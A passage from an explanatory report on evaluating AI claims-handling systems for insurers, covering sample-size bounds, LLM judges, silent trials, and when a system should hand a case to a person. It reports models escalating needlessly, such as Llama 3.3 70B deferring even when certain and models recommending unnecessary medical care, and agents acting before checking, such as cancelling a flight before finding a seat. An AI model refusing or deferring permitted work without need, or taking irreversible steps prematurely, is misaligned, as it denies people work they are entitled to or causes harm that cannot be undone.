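If the insurer tests 60 claims and finds no critical failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. When a system fails on a proportion p of claims, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent claims is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

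*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces this approximation, the "rule of three", to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be after different clean results.

| Claims tested, with no critical failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 similar claims |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 1,800 |
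| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test does not show that. The bound also applies only to the mix of claims tested. A random sample of 300 claims would include about 15 pollution claims, so even if all 300 were clean, up to 18% of pollution recommendations could still contain a critical failure. To lower the bound to 5% for every type of claim, the insurer would need 60 clean claims of each.

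One failure in 60 claims raises the upper bound to 7.7%, and the insurer would need 93 claims with only one failure to bring it back to 5%. If the insurer changes the system to fix that failure, it should test the new version on claims that nobody used to design the fix. Running the same 60 claims five times doesn't count as testing 300 claims, because the repeats provide no information about how the system handles other kinds of file.

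### Checking the judge

Running 400 claims five times produces 2,000 recommendations, probably too many for adjusters to grade, so the insurer may want to use an LLM judge, which it would also have to test. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends separately measuring how often the judge accepts wrong work and how often it rejects correct work.

A high rate of agreement with experts can hide the more dangerous error, which is accepting a wrong recommendation. If 95 of 100 recommendations are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all five mistakes. Dsouza and colleagues tuned their judge until it agreed with an expert on over 95% of 100 held-out conversations. That check is useful, but an insurer should also test its judge on many recommendations that adjusters have found to be wrong.

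The judge's false acceptance rate also affects the sample-size calculation. If the judge misses a fifth of critical failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6.1%, not 4.9%, even when all 60 claims pass.

Judges tend to work better when asked narrow questions rather than broad ones. Dsouza and colleagues found that judges looking for hallucinations in general raised too many false alarms, and got better results from one that only checked whether an answer named insurance products the company didn't sell. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with a majority of three experts only 50% of the time about which of two pieces of work was better. But on single criteria, when people found a violation, three model judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The judges were stricter than the experts overall, so they also rejected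 work that the experts would have passed.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. When Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score the same medical answers for harm, one model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and another's scores for factual harm were 40% of the average. Taking the middle score limits the effect of one unusual judge, but not of a mistake that most of the judges share. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that a judge that gives the same score every time is consistent but not necessarily correct.

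An organisation also needs to check whether its experts agree, because a model judge cannot match adjusters who disagree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human graders. On data with known answers, the test approved eight of the nine judges that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The paper warns against using the test when human agreement is very low, because a judge that provides no useful information could then pass.

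### Running the system silently

A silent trial can show how the system handles new claims, which a test on old claims can't. The system works on cases as they arrive, but staff don't see its output and make their decisions as usual. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The hospital stored a model's predictions of how long children would stay, covering 1,052 admissions, and compared them with what happened. An NHS chest X-ray service also hid its system's output from radiologists, and used the results to choose settings and prepare its safety documents (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

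Claims are harder to check than the length of a hospital stay, because the adjuster's decision may be wrong. When the system and the adjuster disagree, a senior adjuster should decide the claim without knowing which answer is the system's. The senior adjuster should also review some claims on which the two agree, in case both are wrong. If the insurer receives 400 claims a month and 5% of them concern pollution, it will take three months to collect 60 pollution claims.

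A silent trial also can't show whether adjusters will catch the system's errors once they see its recommendations. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation, and blocking it before it can do harm, to measure how often reviewers notice. They also suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a recommendation. If adjusters approve nearly everything immediately, the system is in effect working without approval, and the insurer should test it as such.

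### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the system that the insurer tested. Hsu and colleagues want every firm to list in advance which changes cancel a result and which require only a partial retest. For the claims system, the list might look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All types of claim, then a short silent trial |
| New instructions to the model | All types of claim, because a fix for one can harm another |
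| New policy wording or internal rules | Claims under the new text, with updated criteria |
| New tools or permission to make payments | Critical failures, payment limits and the means of stopping the system |
| New judge model | The judge, against the adjusters' verdicts |

A system's performance can change without any change to the model. The minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) include an example from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength. In tests of simulated cyberattacks, models performed 59% better with ten times the computing budget and no retraining. A supplier could also update a model without the insurer knowing, so Imsirovic recommends contracts that provide notice of important updates and the right to test, though these terms can be hard to obtain.

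The insurer should compare the old and new versions claim by claim. A new version that fixes nine claims and breaks six looks better on average, but it may be worse if two of the six are critical failures. Some differences are due to chance. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, about 5% of outcomes changed between two rounds with the same model, which would mean about 16 changes in a test of 300 claims. Running both versions several times would help separate real changes from chance.

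### What firms do, and whether it is worth the cost

There is little public evidence that insurers test this thoroughly. Imsirovic told regulators in August 2026 that the answer he hears most consistently about oversight is that a human is in the loop. He gets most of his information from conversations and has seen little documentation. Twelve US states were then trying out a set of questions about insurers' AI systems. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* says insurers should be able to produce test results and proof that their controls work.

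Other fields aren't clearly ahead. US banking regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk in April 2026, according to Hsu and colleagues. In medicine, only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, HealthDay (2026) reports. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals vary widely in how they run silent trials and lack clear guidelines for them.

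The main objection is that testing could take more staff time than the system saves, and for a small insurer that may well be true. This example assumes that the system saves 20 minutes per claim, the first round of tests takes 1,000 hours of staff time, and four retests a year take 150 hours each.

| | Large insurer | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours saved per year | 3,333 | 333 |
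| Hours spent on tests in the first year | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Net result in the first year | 1,733 hours saved | 1,267 hours lost |
| Net result in later years | 2,733 hours saved per year | 267 hours lost per year |

At $100 an hour, the first round of tests would cost $100,000, which is less than the cost of wrongly paying a single $250,000 claim. But the small insurer might never face such a claim, and it would still lose time every year.

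An organisation can often reduce the testing it needs by giving the system less to do. Even the large insurer would save only about 167 hours a year by using the system on its 500 pollution claims, while preparing and grading 100 of them for a test could easily take 150 hours. If the insurer can reliably keep pollution claims out of the system, it could leave them to people and avoid that work. The small insurer could use the model only to find documents in a claim file. Adjusters would notice many of its mistakes in that job, so a shorter test might be enough.

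## When should a system hand a case to a person?

An insurer can decide which claims to send to an adjuster by comparing expected costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs L and the system is right with probability p. If the system decides the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If an adjuster decides it, the insurer pays c for the adjuster's time, and the adjuster is wrong at a rate of e, so the expected cost is c + eL. The system should therefore decide only when

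(1 − p)L < c + eL, which means p > 1 − e − c/L

If a wrong decision costs $50,000, the adjuster's time costs $150, and adjusters are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.003 = 94.7%. If adjusters never made mistakes, the threshold would be 99.7%.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if adjusters are wrong 5% of the time | Threshold if adjusters are never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 65% | 70% |
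| $5,000 | 92% | 97% |
| $50,000 | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| $500,000 | 94.97% | 99.97% |

Above about $50,000, higher stakes barely change the middle column, because nearly all the cost of a referral comes from the adjuster's own mistakes. The insurer therefore needs a good estimate of e for the claims the system refers, which are probably harder than average. If adjusters got 20% of these claims wrong, the threshold for a $50,000 mistake would fall to 79.7%.

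The rule also needs a good estimate of p. Suppose the system assigns 99% confidence to a group of claims but is right on only 90% of them. It will decide these claims itself at an expected cost of $5,000 each, when referral would cost $2,650. Over 100 such claims, the insurer can expect to lose $235,000 more than if it had referred them.

### Models choose very different thresholds

An insurer could let the model decide when to hand a case to a person, but models differ widely in how readily they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how often a simple prediction rule was right in similar cases. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 54% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it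 was above 100%, so that model would tend to escalate even when certain to be right.

GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of decisions about toxic comments.

Telling a model the penalties for errors does not reliably fix its decisions. When the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without that information, 76% with it, and 87% when it also had more time to reason. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four older models the relative penalties for missing diabetes and raising a false alarm. The models' judgements shifted in the right direction as each penalty rose in only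 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model to write out the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly almost every time. But the prompt included the accuracy figure, and without it the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time. Ordinary software can compare p with a threshold, so the harder problem is estimating p.

### How well does confidence sort cases?

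A risk-coverage curve shows whether a confidence score is good enough to decide which claims go to a person. To draw one, an insurer ranks past claims by the system's confidence, highest first, then calculates the error rate in the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Coverage is the share of claims the system would decide, and risk is the error rate within that share. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as the system decides fewer claims. A flat curve means that using the score is no better than choosing claims to refer at random.

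Two models with the same overall accuracy can have quite different curves. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The target was for the system and clinicians together to get at least 76% of audits right.

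| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Right on the half it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases sent to a clinician to meet the target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more clinician time because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and the only threshold that met the target required sending every case to a clinician.

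A target of 76% is low for medical work, and the results depend on an unmeasured assumption that clinicians get 90% of referred cases right. No system reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept, no matter how few it kept. If a mistake cost $50,000 and a review cost $150, clinicians would probably have to handle nearly all the audits.

The study also shows why an organisation should leave a margin when it sets a threshold. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds passed the test on new cases when the researchers aimed five points above the target, compared with 46% when they left no margin.

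### Estimating the chance of error

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models whether they would keep or withdraw each of 524 answers, and whether they would bet on it, in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.7% of all the questions correctly, and 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, and the few it withdrew were right as often as the ones it kept.

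DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of all questions correctly, but only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. The reversal was so consistent that the model may have misread the question about its confidence, but a firm that automated the cases where the model was most confident would still have accepted mostly wrong answers. The test covered general reasoning, not professional work. Even the models whose confidence was useful had at least one type of task where it predicted correct answers little better than chance.

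Another method is to run the same case several times and see how often the answers agree. An insurance claim that gets the same decision in nine runs out of ten looks safer than one that splits five to five. But agreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as applying the usual rule instead of the insurer's own. The method's usefulness also varies between models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested four small models with a version that groups answers by meaning. This version was the best method on trivia questions for one model, while the other three did better overall when it was combined with another signal.

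The broadest comparison on specialist cases comes from medicine, where *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on consultations. The methods used stated confidence, agreement, or the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. None of the three approaches was dependable. Some stated-confidence methods did better than the others on two sets of cases but clearly worse on a third.

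A model's confidence can be misleading when information is missing. In one illustration, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis with 98% confidence. When the patient then mentions diarrhoea, the model switches to a urinary tract infection with 95% confidence. Ren and colleagues' method lists which symptoms support the diagnosis, which contradict it and which the patient has not yet mentioned. It beat the other methods on all three sets of cases, though the researchers designed both the method and the test.

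A verifier checks the answer in a separate step. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers. On school science questions, checking reduced one model's error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% on the 80% of answers it rated most reliable. On questions about common misconceptions, checking lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a simpler score based on word probabilities lowered it to 37.5%.

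A program can also look for warning signs in a model's visible reasoning. On logic puzzles, Sourav and Balwani flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers before the model finished, but only 36% of those from the larger Llama3-70B.

Learned deferral uses past cases to train a program that predicts whether the system or a person will do better on a new case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a related method to content moderation. It trains a program to predict when the model is right, then sets the threshold from reviewers' hourly pay (c in the rule above) and the business lost when errors drive customers away (L). There is less evidence from specialist work. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) used learned deferral on medical text, but it passed hard cases to a larger model instead of a person.

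Once a system is live, the insurer usually learns whether an answer was right only if someone reviews it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a few lucky successes, a program may start deciding a type of case alone and so stop receiving the reviews that would correct it. The paper's method assumes the program has the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have arrived. An insurer could get similar protection by having adjusters check a random sample of the claims the system decided alone.

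### When new cases differ from old ones

Conformal methods give a mathematical guarantee about how often a system's shortlist of answers includes the right one. For example, an insurer takes 99 past claims with known answers, records how implausible the system rated the right answer for each, and uses the 90th-lowest score as a cut-off. For each new claim, the shortlist contains every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off, and it will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. If only "pay" is on the shortlist, the system can pay, but if both "pay" and "deny" are on it, an adjuster decides.

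The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers all claims, including those where the system keeps both possible answers and so can't miss the right one. Suppose the system keeps both answers for 400 of 1,000 claims and only one for the other 600. If it keeps the right answer for 900 claims overall, it is right on only 500 of the 600 it decides, or 83%.

The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conventional prediction models for kidney disease on a different group of patients. The right answer stayed among the possible answers in only 22% to 25% of cases, against a target of 90%. A drop like that is a useful warning, but people can detect it only if they learn the true answers.

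A model can produce different results on the same questions if the operator changes its settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied how random the output was and how far they compressed the model to save memory. Tests that kept the original settings could substantially overstate how often the right answer would be retained in use.

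A system can also meet a guarantee about errors by answering almost nothing, which makes the guarantee useless. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require the system to answer a minimum share of cases. When they moved a system from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, their method approved no threshold, which is inconvenient but safer than approving a bad one.

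*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows how badly confidence measures can fail on unfamiliar text. It tested small models on picking out names in financial documents. On familiar text, the models made errors in 34.3% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence. On moderately different text, keeping only high-confidence sentences cut the error rate from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25%. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence measure could identify a usefully large group of error-free sentences.

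### Triggers that ignore the model's confidence

Because confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar cases, an organisation also needs fixed rules that send a case to a person however confident the model is. The insurer's might look like this:

| Trigger | Rule | How the insurer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Refer every pollution claim | The category in the claim record |
| Jurisdiction | Refer claims under any law on which nobody has tested the system | The location in the claim record |
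| Amount at stake | Refer claims above $250,000 | The amount claimed, not the model's estimate |
| Missing documents | Refer if there is no policy wording or damage report | A checklist for each type of claim |
| Conflicting sources | Refer if documents disagree about the date or cause of the loss | A model or person has to read the documents |

The last rule is the hardest to automate, because software can't act on a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Amoei and colleagues suggest further triggers for handing medical cases to a person, including unusual symptoms, unsupported citations and answers that change between runs.

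In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) built a prototype for commercial underwriting with six hard-stop rules. One rule refers a motor application to a person if the driver has had at least two major violations in three years. In one test, a courier firm's main driver had convictions for drunk and reckless driving and had caused an accident. The prototype referred the application, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a single prompt, missed the driver's record and quoted a premium of $5,200.

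On 20 fictional applications, the prototype handled all six hard-stop cases correctly and Claude handled five. Claude scored higher overall, 75% to 70%, because the prototype left softer judgements to a weaker model. The prototype's rules also rely on a model to read the application form, so they could still miss a driver whose violations the model misread.

Agents are poor at noticing such triggers on their own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of knowing when to stop, so newer models won't necessarily do much better.

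Some agents stopped too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat might cancel first and then find no suitable seat. An insurer should therefore run its checks before the agent gets permission to pay or contact a customer.

Little public evidence shows how well referral rules work in live systems. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that insurers mostly use AI to sort applications, extract data and detect fraud, and rarely to make whole commercial underwriting decisions. Some insurers say AI has cut underwriting time by about 30%, but that figure doesn't show which cases they referred or whether they chose the right ones.

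### The cost of referring too much

Sending every doubtful case to a person can make results worse. If the system is right on 99% of a group of vehicle claims, the expected cost per claim is $500 when the system decides and $2,650 when it refers the claim to an adjuster. Most of the extra cost comes from mistakes by adjusters, though adjusters probably make fewer mistakes on easy claims.

In medicine, models often escalate cases unnecessarily. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians in deciding whether a patient could manage at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. However, fewer referrals did not always mean better advice. Qwen2.5-32B was less likely than several other models to say that patients could not manage at home,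 but some rewordings of the prompt made its advice considerably more harmful.

Wording affected the models more than the physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, but about 10 percentage points less often when the same patient wrote in a more emotional or colloquial style. A clinic that used it to decide who needs an appointment might give most of its slots to the most expressive patients. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

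A system can sometimes ask a question instead of referring the case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets clinical models request more information, since a needless referral can delay care and add to clinicians' work. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a similar option for office work. If a customer with two orders asks to cancel one, the agent can ask a colleague which order the customer means, and follow a default if nobody replies in time. For a payment or a cancellation, the safe default is to do nothing.

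### Limits on reviewers' time

A referral rate is hard to judge without converting it into hours of work. If the insurer refers 30% of 10,000 claims a year and each referral takes an hour and a half, it needs 4,500 hours of work a year, or almost three full-time adjusters.

Overloaded adjusters also make more mistakes. If most referred claims turn out to be fine, adjusters may start approving them with little thought, a problem called alert fatigue in hospitals. Suppose a team gets 5% of claims wrong when it reviews 40 a day and 10% when it reviews 80. The system is right on 92% of the extra 40, which is below the 94.7% threshold, so under the rule they should be referred. The table shows the expected cost per day if every mistake costs $50,000.

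| | System decides the extra 40 | Same team reviews all 80 | Second team reviews the extra 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusters' time | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Adjusters' mistakes | $100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| System's mistakes | $160,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $266,000 | $412,000 | $212,000 |

The rule is right only if the insurer hires the second team. If it can't, it should let the system decide the extra claims, because referring them would also worsen decisions on the first 40.

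A backlog has a similar effect, since each referral makes other claims wait. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold depends on the length of the queue. If one more referral caused $1,000 of delay to other claims, the threshold would drop from 94.7% to 92.7% for a $50,000 mistake and from 92% to 72% for a $5,000 mistake. The insurer should therefore take small claims out of the queue first. In their model, the system must answer every new case once the queue is full. A hospital should not copy this rule, because a dangerous case may need another clinician instead of an automatic answer.

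### What the person should receive

A referral saves little time if the adjuster has to start again from the whole file. Singh and Bhowmick's prototype sends the underwriter the rule that the application broke, the risk assessment, a record of each step and a recommended action. CHAP adds a stated reason for stopping, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict between policies, and its handovers between people list the next action and anything that blocks it. For the leaking fuel tank in the earlier testing example, a good handover might contain the following:

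| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether to pay, for the senior pollution adjuster to decide |
| Evidence | The inspection report calls the crack recent, but the maintenance log shows fuel levels falling since January |
| Doubt | The policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones |
| Unanswered question | When did the leak begin? |
| Deadline | The insurer must notify its reinsurer by 3 June |
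| Actions so far | The agent has requested the fuel delivery records and has paid nothing |

This table omits the recommendation so that the adjuster can form a view before seeing it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises. The adjuster should see the original documents as well as the summary, because the system may have left out an important page.

The same guide recommends naming the person who owns each decision, since otherwise nobody is accountable for the result. That person needs the authority to reject the recommendation, request more documents and stop the agent. The insurer should also make it as easy to reject a recommendation as to approve it. If an adjuster can approve with one click but must write a page to overrule, tired adjusters will approve some wrong recommendations.
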